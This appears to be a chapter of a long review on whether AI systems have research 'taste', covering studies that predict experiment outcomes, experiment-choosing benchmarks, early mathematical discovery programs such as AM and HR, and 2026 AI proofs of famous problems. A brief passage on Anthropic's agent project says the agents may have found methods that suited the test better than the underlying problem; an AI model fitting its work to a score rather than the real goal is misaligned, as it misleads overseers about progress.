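Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a task closer to a researcher's own choices. The model had to predict which of two methods for the same purpose, such as two ways to bypass a model's safety rules, works better. A method counted as better if it won on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, connected it to a paper search, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was too new for the model to have read about. It chose correctly for 77.0% of them.

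Before training, GPT-4.1 scored just over 51%. Wen and colleagues treat this as no better than guessing, but they gave credit only when the model chose correctly with the two options in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training clearly helped, but as with Scientific Judge, part of the gain may come from the model choosing more consistently when the order changes.

For a human baseline, five specialists in each of five topics judged a total of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system for 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the best specialist in each topic, which were right for 27 pairs (60.0%), and called this a ceiling for human performance. That score isn't evidence of skill, because the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would score 69% on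 average.

The specialists therefore showed no sign that they could do this task in nine minutes. The comparison with the system is less certain because it rests on a difference of seven pairs. The larger test is better evidence that the system had learned something.

New methods usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whichever idea was newer. They also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons from the study in which researchers carried out human and AI ideas, and it was right on 21 (63.6%). Each compared a new idea with an existing method, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the existing method won.

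Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1% by the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years as the training pairs, so the model could have learned what tends to win on each leaderboard. Most of its advantage disappeared on newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, where the best version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

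Both studies examined whether models predict better if they reason in writing first. Wen and colleagues got good results only when they trained the model on answers without reasoning. Training it on its own written reasoning left its accuracy at about 48%. Mule and colleagues did better with reinforcement learning, and their most accurate model on Wen and colleagues' test pairs wrote out its reasons. That weakens the idea that this kind of judgement has to stay tacit. However, the model's explanations became shorter during training, and it sometimes claimed that one idea was more recent even though the descriptions contained no dates, so its stated reasons may have had little to do with its predictions.

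### Predicting how much an idea will help

A researcher choosing among many experiments also wants to know how large each effect will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose and carry out changes to working solutions for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. Five leading models then read the code and the proposed change and predicted the new score. The researchers analysed 269 changes and measured each one's effect on the score in standard deviations of the effects for that task.

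Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and a linear fit to its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). Under a simple bell-curve model, the idea a forecaster ranks highest delivers on average a fraction √*R*² of the gain from the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5.

Half of the changes came from instructions to make the score worse. These changes were meant to be plausible, but some were probably easy to recognise as bad ideas. Choosing between ideas that are all meant to help could therefore be harder. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's *R*² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

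Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They fitted a line giving the predicted change for each actual change. Its slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2 went with a prediction of about 1.2. But even an ideal forecaster would show this pattern. If nothing about the results were foreseeable, the best prediction would always be "no change", and every large change would look underestimated.

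Someone planning experiments has the prediction and wants to know the result, so they need the slope of actual change against predicted change, which is the reverse of the reported slope. In a straight-line fit, the two slopes multiply to *R*², so dividing *R*² by the reported slope gives the average actual change for each unit of predicted change.

| Model | *R*² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
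|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1, the average result is about 0.8. Someone who plans around the models' predictions will, on average, see smaller improvements and milder setbacks than predicted.

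Forecasts like these can already save computing time. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts for groups of training runs that differ in their settings. After a fifth of the training budget, the model predicted which run would end up best, and only that run continued. For runs that trained language models from scratch, this method came very close to the best final result and used at least a third less computing than the usual method of continuing the runs that are currently ahead. For later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, the forecasts were no better than the usual method.

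### Knowing which predictions to trust

Models and people both appear to do worse in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and specialists about 20%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

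The specialists' one clear advantage was in judging which results they could predict without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to predict to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

Suppose 100 experiments fall into those two groups, 20 predictable and 80 not. A specialist would be right about 16 of the predictable ones and 4 of the others, which gives the overall score of 20%. The specialist could skip the 20 predictable experiments and be wrong about only four. A researcher relying on a model with the same overall score couldn't safely skip any experiments if the model's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

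In the neuroscience test, the models did tend to be more accurate when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model may contain useful information about its uncertainty that its self-ratings don't reflect.

### Choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

Besides forecasting, a researcher choosing experiments has to think of options, interpret results and decide when to stop. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested all of this on eight AI research tasks, each with a fixed goal and a score. The model being tested could only describe experiments and read reports. A second AI agent, the same one in every trial, wrote and ran the code. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

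Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They measured a model's taste by how much less computing it needed to match a given result. A model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, as if it had matched the experts' final results in about 17 hours. With only eight tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

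By this measure, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The two rates probably differ because progress flattens late in a run, so a slightly better choice of experiments can save many hours.

The experts still did some things better. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. The newest models' accuracy was about halfway between that of assuming nothing would change and the best that random variation allows.

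An older model, Opus 5.0, seemed to make better choices when it was forced to keep thinking while experiments ran, although the gain could be due to chance. Before running an experiment, it often wrote down numerical predictions and listed conditions for abandoning the experiment. Nanda recommends that beginners write down such predictions, and Fischbach's early, decisive experiment serves the same purpose as the conditions for abandoning one.

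AI may do much worse without a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and no expert tried them without a score. But most research has no scoring rule, and researchers have to build a good measure of progress as part of the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a larger project with a fixed goal. In April 2026, the company published the results of a project in which a group of Claude agents worked on a problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise the training of a stronger one? The supervisor's own performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

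(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as long, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents chose better experiments hour for hour. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited the test better than the problem behind it. Anthropic also says that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents therefore didn't have to decide whether this gap was worth closing or how to measure it.

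### What 129 detours can show

In everyday research, the goal is less clear and each step depends on the last. Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the suggested step or the researcher's was better.

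The best model available in November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, a score of 50% would typically vary by about 4 points by chance, so 64% is clearly above half.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, and warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and 10 of them lead to detours. The model improves 6.4 of those 10 and does no harm on the rest of them, but chooses worse than the researcher on 9 of the other 90. If every gain and loss is the same size, handing over all 100 decisions is a net loss of 2.6.

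Anthropic's own check suggests the losses could be much larger. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The table applies both rates to the same 100 decisions.

| Researcher's move | Decisions | Model's step better | Model's step not better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a detour | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
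| Already strong | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| All | 100 | 24.4 | 75.6 |

On these figures, the model would win half the time only if about 68% of the researcher's moves led to detours. The calculation is rough because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and some of the 72 may be ties. It also counts every decision equally, though avoiding one detour might save a week and choosing the second-best step elsewhere might lose an hour.

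The judge's verdicts are also doubtful because it knew how the researcher's step had turned out, whereas nobody had tried the model's step. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers thought less of AI ideas once someone had carried them out, and the same might have happened with the models' suggestions here. The check on strong moments shows that the judge doesn't always favour AI suggestions. But a judge that looked only at whether the researcher's step had worked would also favour the models in the first set and the researchers in the second.

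The increase from 51% to 64% is harder to dismiss, because both models were tested on the same moments. Newer models might write more persuasive suggestions, but more probably they have become better at avoiding this kind of mistake. That could make them useful advisers even if they would be poor replacements for researchers. A researcher who could recognise the better of two suggestions would benefit from the 6.4 improvements and ignore the bad advice.

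### Tasks that researchers hand over

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. The tasks came from the everyday work of OpenAI's researchers.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
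| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

People chose which tasks to hand over, so these are not a random sample of research, and the averages depend on the mix of tasks as well as the agents' ability. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and the serving code made up the rest, the average would be 36%. If monitoring rose to half, the average would rise to 52% even if the agents had not improved. The mix could also shift toward harder tasks as people came to trust the agents.

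More importantly, a researcher had already decided that each task was worth doing. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. That is weak evidence about how much planning they do, because an agent can decide to abandon a project in one sentence. OpenAI's data on steering are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

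### Does most progress need taste?

Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, but gives two arguments that this may not hold AI back for long. The first is that AI research rarely depends on big new ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. So even if Claude never becomes good at choosing problems, people can set the direction while it does the rest.

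Jaffe and Sherburn's results support part of this. They sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a major component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. About 72% of those combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% changed a component. On short projects with a clear score, people and models could both make progress without inventing a major new component.

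But even if most steps are small, most of the progress may come from the few large ones. Ninety-nine improvements of 1% multiply performance by about 2.7 (1.01⁹⁹), so a single idea that triples it would contribute more than all of them together. Anthropic names some of the rare breakthroughs but doesn't measure how much of the total progress came from them. Many of the small steps since 2017 have been improvements to the Transformer, and they would have been worth less if researchers had chosen a worse design. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

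Incremental work also needs judgement. Researchers have to decide what to scale up and which faults to fix, because large training runs are too expensive for them to try every option. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. If so, choosing among them has become more important.

The argument also implies more acceleration than its own assumptions allow. Anthropic supposes that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, research could go at most 20 times faster. Anthropic describes the acceleration as compounding, but it could compound only up to that limit unless AI also took over some of the direction-setting.

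### Is taste just another capability?

Anthropic also argues that AI may learn taste. Models once struggled to explain jokes, infer what people were thinking and solve linguistic riddles, but later became good at all three. Anthropic sees the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that research judgement is improving in the same way. It adds that every capability it can measure has improved along a similar curve.

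On tests built by several independent groups, models have become better at tactical judgement, which includes choosing experiments and predicting their results. It was wrong to argue in 2024 that machines couldn't do this at all.

The comparison with jokes has two weaknesses. The list contains only skills that models acquired, so it can't show how often models fail to acquire such skills. People can also judge an explanation of a joke within seconds, but may need years to judge the value of a research direction. People learn tactical choices much faster than strategic ones because the feedback comes sooner, and the same is probably true of models.

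A claim about every capability that Anthropic can measure also doesn't cover those it can't. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Strategic judgement has always been hard to measure, and there is less evidence for it. On the TASTE proposals, the best of 19 models scored 60%, where guessing scores 50%. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early results of a test called InnovationEval that the answer is still no. Anthropic concedes that more computing and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, although it thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

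Models have one advantage over people in learning from slow feedback. A supervisor might see 45 projects finish in a career, while Wen and colleagues trained their system on 6,000 comparisons. A useful cue too faint for one person to notice could be obvious in a sample that large. This is a good reason to expect models to become better than people at predicting which methods will work, at least in fields that publish many comparable results.

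Those records provide much less evidence about which problems deserve the effort. Each of the 6,000 comparisons shows which method did better on a set of benchmarks, but not whether doing well on them matters. The records also leave out projects that nobody tried. Agents could supply some of the missing evidence by carrying out the options a researcher turned down, as Kanke's second agent does with small experiments. That is practical when an experiment takes an afternoon, but few laboratories have the resources to do it with three-year projects.

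## Programs that try to recognise interesting mathematics

A program that does mathematics needs no laboratory, so it can follow up thousands of options that a person would turn down, but it soon has too many. If it starts with 115 concepts and combines every pair into a new one, it has 6,670 concepts after one round, and a second round would add about 22 million. Keeping only the true results doesn't help much. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) describes a scheme from the 1950s that lists everything that follows from a set of axioms but yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

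The program needs a measure of interestingness, meaning how much reason mathematicians have to keep a statement or concept, think about it and build on it. Interestingness combines importance with fruitfulness and applies to theorems and definitions as well as problems.

Interestingness is different from truth, difficulty and surprise. The sums 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on are all true, but nobody needs a list of them, and mathematicians can learn a lot from a conjecture that turns out to be false. Multiplying a pair of hundred-digit numbers by hand is hard but teaches nothing, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. Pythagoras's theorem is still interesting though it no longer surprises mathematicians, and many surprising patterns are accidents.

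### How AM found the primes

Lenat (1976), in *AM*, described an early program built around a measure of this kind. It worked in a loop:

1. AM started with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, such as equality and union. Each was a form with about 25 fields, including a definition, examples and a number for the concept's worth.
2. A collection of 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb, proposed tasks such as finding examples of a concept. Each proposal came with reasons, and the reasons had scores.
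3. AM put the tasks on an agenda, ranked by the number and strength of the reasons for each.
4. It carried out the top task, using heuristics to fill in fields, create new concepts or propose more tasks, and then returned to the agenda.

The ranking mattered because there were about 4,000 possible tasks at any moment, and each took 10 to 20 seconds. Lenat estimated that typically only about six would be sensible.

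By its 57th task, AM had progressed from sets to whole numbers and multiplication. In task 65 it worked out the divisors of 26 numbers. Following a heuristic to look at extreme cases, AM then looked for numbers with very few divisors in task 66. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one divisor. It found 24 numbers with two divisors (such as 13) and 11 numbers with three (such as 49), all 11 of which were perfect squares.

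In task 67, AM took the square roots of those 11 numbers and found that every root had exactly two divisors. A person can see why from the example of 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. AM couldn't prove anything, but it put the chance of a coincidence below 0.001 and raised the score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the score for numbers with three from 200 to 700. The user then told AM to call the numbers with two divisors "primes".

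The higher scores led AM to look at primes again. By task 80 it had conjectured the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which states that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. In task 106 it conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture from 1742. AM printed a warning that this conjecture would be "cute but useless", because primes had come from division and the conjecture was about addition.

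Lenat thought the warning was correct, but it was a poor judgement of fruitfulness. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture had already helped mathematicians develop sieve methods, which they use on many other problems about primes. AM's rule was based only on where a concept came from, and did not account for what people might learn by trying to prove something about it.

### What the programming language and the reader contributed

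AM grew to about 300 concepts and then made little progress. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or powers, which stopped its work on number theory. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed the slowdown to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. AM's rules came from set theory, and they became less useful as its concepts moved away from sets.

Lenat tried to have a program discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. This was much harder than expected, which led him and John Seely Brown to reconsider why AM had worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, they ask where the meaning of AM's concepts lies, and give a crucial role to the way the program represented them. As Haase (1986) summarises their argument in *Discovery Systems*, AM wrote its concepts in LISP, a programming language with mathematical roots, so a small change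 to the code for one mathematical idea often produced the code for another.

A LISP test for whether two lists are equal can go through both lists, checking that the items match, until both run out. Removing the comparison of items leaves a test for whether the lists are the same length. AM made a change of this kind while developing the concept of number. In a less suitable programming language, most small changes would have produced nonsense.

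Haase calculated that multiplication was one step from AM's starting definitions and divisors were five steps away, so an exhaustive search would have found both. He gave AM more credit for defining numbers and for marking primes as interesting.

Human readers also contributed to AM's apparent discoveries. To get from lists to numbers, AM replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so that any list of three items became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers". In a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that Lenat supplied the link between the lists and the general idea of quantity. Anyone who then reads that AM "discovered multiplication" interprets the claim using knowledge of arithmetic that the program lacked.

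AM also took a user's naming of a concept as a sign that the user found it interesting. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) counted 43 heuristics for scoring a concept's interest, 33 of which based it on the interest of something else. A single hint from the user could therefore steer much of a run. But in the run that Lenat published, the user named the primes only after AM's own rules had raised their score to 600. The name may still have helped to keep them near the top of the agenda.

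One of Lenat's experiments shows how much AM's apparent good judgement depended on its audience. When AM alternated between its top-ranked task and a random one, it took only twice as long to make progress, but it no longer seemed like a rational researcher to people watching.

### Six measures of interest

Colton and colleagues compared AM with four later programs, including Colton's own, called HR, and found six kinds of measure.

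| Measure | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether a conjecture holds for the examples it has |
| Novelty | Whether a result repeats an earlier one or follows easily from it |
| Surprisingness | How different the connected concepts are |
| Applicability | What share of the examples a concept covers |
| Comprehensibility | How simple the definition is |
| Utility | Whether the result helps with a task set by the user |

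HR calculates surprisingness when it conjectures that two definitions describe the same thing. If *A* and *B* are the sets of earlier concepts used to build each definition, the score is

surprisingness = (number of concepts in only one of *A* and *B*) / (number in either)

AM discovered that the numbers with three divisors are the squares of primes. If a program builds "numbers with three divisors" from two concepts, divisors and counting divisors, and "squares of primes" from those two plus primes, multiplication and squares, then three of the five concepts appear on only one side. The score is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. The conjecture that even squares are the same as square even numbers uses the same concepts on both sides, so it scores 0.

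This matches most people's view of the two conjectures, but the score depends on how the program built its definitions. An unnecessary step in one of them would raise the score without improving the conjecture. HR reduces this problem by keeping only the simpler of two definitions once it has a proof that they are equivalent.

Two programs can compute the same measure and respond to it in opposite ways, depending on which response someone decided in advance was better. One such measure is applicability, the share of examples that fit a concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, primes have an applicability of 25% and even primes have 1%. One program might discard the concept of even primes because only one number fits it, while another might report the conjecture that 2 is the only even prime.

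The most successful of the five programs relied heavily on decisions of that kind. Graffiti, by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz, proposes inequalities between properties of networks, and more than 60 papers have investigated its conjectures. Many of these properties take a long time to compute, so almost any limit on their values is useful. Fajtlowicz had therefore settled much of the question of importance before the program started. He also removed conjectures he could easily prove and sent promising ones to specialists.

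### Learning from mathematicians' choices

Newer programs learn a measure of interestingness instead of using a hand-written one. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write measures as short programs and improve them by trial. These measures led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written ones. But Gangloff points out that the only test of a measure was how many concepts it helped to produce, which doesn't show whether mathematicians would want those concepts.

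Gangloff studied which theorems mathematicians single out as interesting, taking most of the data from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. A theorem counted as interesting if Mathlib contributors had listed it among a file's main results (3,205 theorems), if it appeared on a list such as "100 theorems", or if the documentation gave it a name (1,684 theorems). A simple statistical model then predicted these choices from features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the length of the chain of earlier results the theorem builds on. This last feature is a rough version of Hardy's idea of depth.

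The table shows how often each method ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one from the same branch of mathematics. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Later use in other proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
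| All features of the statement and proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model reading the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features plus the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

No single feature did as well as the combination, which counts against programs that rely on only one. The language model was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, so a current model might do better.

Gangloff also found that one shared set of weights worked almost as well as separate weights for each kind of choice. For main results, the shared weights scored 75.8% and the separate weights 78.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so the shared weights kept 91% of the improvement over guessing. For the other two kinds of choice, they kept 98% and 99%. Separate weights for each branch of mathematics were also unnecessary, although individual authors had small, consistent preferences.

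The groups favoured similar features, but this is weaker than agreeing on which theorems are interesting, and they mostly picked different ones. For any two of the three kinds of choice, only 3% to 10% of the theorems chosen in either were chosen in both.

The features may also partly detect which result an author was working towards. Contributors often prove a series of small results to reach a large one, so the main result tends to depend on a long chain of earlier ones whether or not anyone else cares about it. Gangloff checked that a theorem's position in its file didn't explain the scores, which rules out the simplest version of this worry.

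### People and models rating the same problems

Another approach is to ask people directly how interesting they find problems. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people online who had studied some university mathematics. Each person rated 10 of 18 problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100. The problems were taken or adapted from American school competitions. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

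Each model's average ratings of interest correlated with people's at about 0.69 to 0.88, depending on the model. The ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at about 0.85, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. However, there were only 18 problems, and one was a deliberately dull control, "What is 28 + 13?". Problems like this, which nobody could disagree about, may have raised the correlations.

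Interest ratings were also more closely related to difficulty ratings in models than in people. A person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings on average, compared with 90% or more for the models trained to reason at length. Some of this gap may be noise in people's ratings, since each person rated a problem only once. If the rest is real, a program that uses such a model to choose problems will tend to choose hard ones.

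The average ratings don't show how much people differ. Ratings from OpenAI's o3 would have to move by an average of 21.9 points to match the spread of human ratings, compared with 9.5 points for one half of the human group to match the other. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much qualities such as a simple, elegant statement matter to them. The contestants' answers covered the whole scale, while most models gave only one or two different answers to each question in 50 attempts.

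The agreement didn't extend to problems written by AI. Thirty more people rated problems written by three models, without knowing their source. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and theirs was 0.34, which could easily be chance. A program that explores mathematics would have to judge its own suggestions, so this result matters more for such a program than the agreement on human problems. Neither test shows whether models can judge research mathematics, since a competition problem can be fun to solve without leading to further mathematics.

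### Two striking coincidences

In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1. The sum is interesting only because of where the two large numbers appear. 196,884 is in the formula for a function that number theorists had studied since the nineteenth century, and 196,883 is the smallest number of dimensions in which a huge collection of symmetries called the monster can act. The match was the first sign of a deep relationship between two subjects with no known connection, though at the time it looked like an accident. The relationship is now called monstrous moonshine. Richard Borcherds proved the main conjecture about it in 1992 and later won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

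The decimal digits of pi contain six nines in a row, starting at the 762nd place. If the digits were random, the chance of such a run starting so early would be about 0.07%. AM's threshold for ruling out coincidence was 0.1%, so its test would have marked the nines as interesting, even though nobody has learned anything from them.

AM's test goes wrong here because people chose the pattern after seeing the digits. The chance of an early run of any digit is about 0.7%, and people would have been just as struck by 123456. McKay had also noticed his pattern by chance, so a small probability doesn't distinguish his pattern from the run of digits.

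Checking the numbers that came next distinguished the two cases. The next number in the number theorists' formula is 21,493,760, which is 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876, where 21,296,876 is the next dimension associated with the monster. The pattern therefore held for a number that McKay hadn't used to find it. The digits after the six nines are 837, which follow no pattern. A program could make both checks long before anyone knew whether a new subject would develop, but it would need information about where the numbers came from.

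### Whether the statement is enough

Colton and colleagues remark that Fermat's Last Theorem could easily have ended up in a textbook appendix if it hadn't been so difficult to prove. It was fruitful because of the attempts to prove it, which nobody could have predicted from its statement.

Gangloff's results seem to suggest the opposite. Once the model had the features of a theorem's statement and proof, adding data on the theorem's later use in other proofs changed the scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. But contributors list a file's main results in its documentation, often before anyone has had much chance to use them, so later use could hardly have influenced many of those choices. The finding is about what mathematicians single out, which can differ from what proves fruitful decades later.

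Gangloff tried to predict which results from 20,144 mathematics papers, dated 2010 to 2018, appeared in the papers' introductions. Predictions from features of the statement scored only 52.9%, where guessing scores 50%. Features of the proof raised the score to 62.6%, but a person choosing a problem has no proof to measure. A language model scored 66.9%, and did slightly better on papers posted after its release, so its score didn't come only from memorised famous results. A reader who knows the subject can evidently learn more from a statement than a program that measures its length can.

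Choosing between close versions of a theorem was harder still. Gangloff had a language model write duller variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 real results. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the real result 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant.

Later use was the best guide to which definitions in Mathlib were main ones, scoring 67.7%, compared with 60.9% for features available at the start and 54.9% for the language model. This makes sense because a definition proves nothing by itself and is valuable for the theorems that use it. Gangloff suggests that a program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. The program AM did something similar in 1976, when it gave numbers with two divisors (the primes) a score of only 100 until it found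 a conjecture about them.

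## Who decides what matters when proofs are abundant

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People had chosen nearly all of those problems, some more than a century earlier, so the proofs show what AI can do once somebody has chosen a problem. The proofs also started an argument among mathematicians about who should choose the problems from now on.

### Where the problems came from

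The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, offering a million dollars for each solution. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the answer is yes.

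According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids with no viscosity, or internal friction. To the staff's surprise, the agents solved that one. Navier–Stokes then looked the most promising, so the staff moved agents to it from the other prize problems. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Clay Institute had judged the problem important 26 years earlier, so the staff only had to judge how tractable it was, which they did within days using evidence from the agents' own work.

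The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. If it is true, an infinite set of numbers, the zeros of a certain function, all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the hypothesis. Claude didn't succeed that time, but it raised the share of zeros known to be on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Nobody had asked for that result, but number theorists had worked on the percentage for decades, so Claude didn't have to discover that it was worth improving. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof he had found with Claude.

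Between these two proofs, OpenAI released 372 other results in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so the model made progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

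This shows that AI can transform a field without choosing its problems. It doesn't show that AI is bad at choosing them, because nobody asked it to choose.

### Famous problems as tests

OpenAI said one of its reasons was to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Anthropic presented its August result as a way to learn what Claude can do. A famous open problem suits both purposes because many experts have failed to solve it, the model can't have memorised the answer, and a program can check the proof. Scientific American adds that the objectivity of mathematics fits the companies' goal of building superhuman intelligence.

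A problem can be a good test without being fruitful. The companies mostly got fruitful problems anyway, because mathematicians had made these problems famous partly for their fruitfulness. But a problem's official statement may not capture everything that made people care about it. The Clay Institute's wording allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Scientific American expected some mathematicians to call this a loophole, since it isn't clear that the method could work without the force. OpenAI solved the problem as the institute had stated it, but whether that version was the one most worth solving is a matter of taste that checking the proof doesn't settle.

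OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also offered a broader defence, acknowledging the disruption to mathematicians but saying that "the world deserves to understand how the universe works" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*). That is a good reason to want answers to deep questions, but a weaker one for publishing proofs that hardly anyone can follow.

### Difficulty as a guide to good problems

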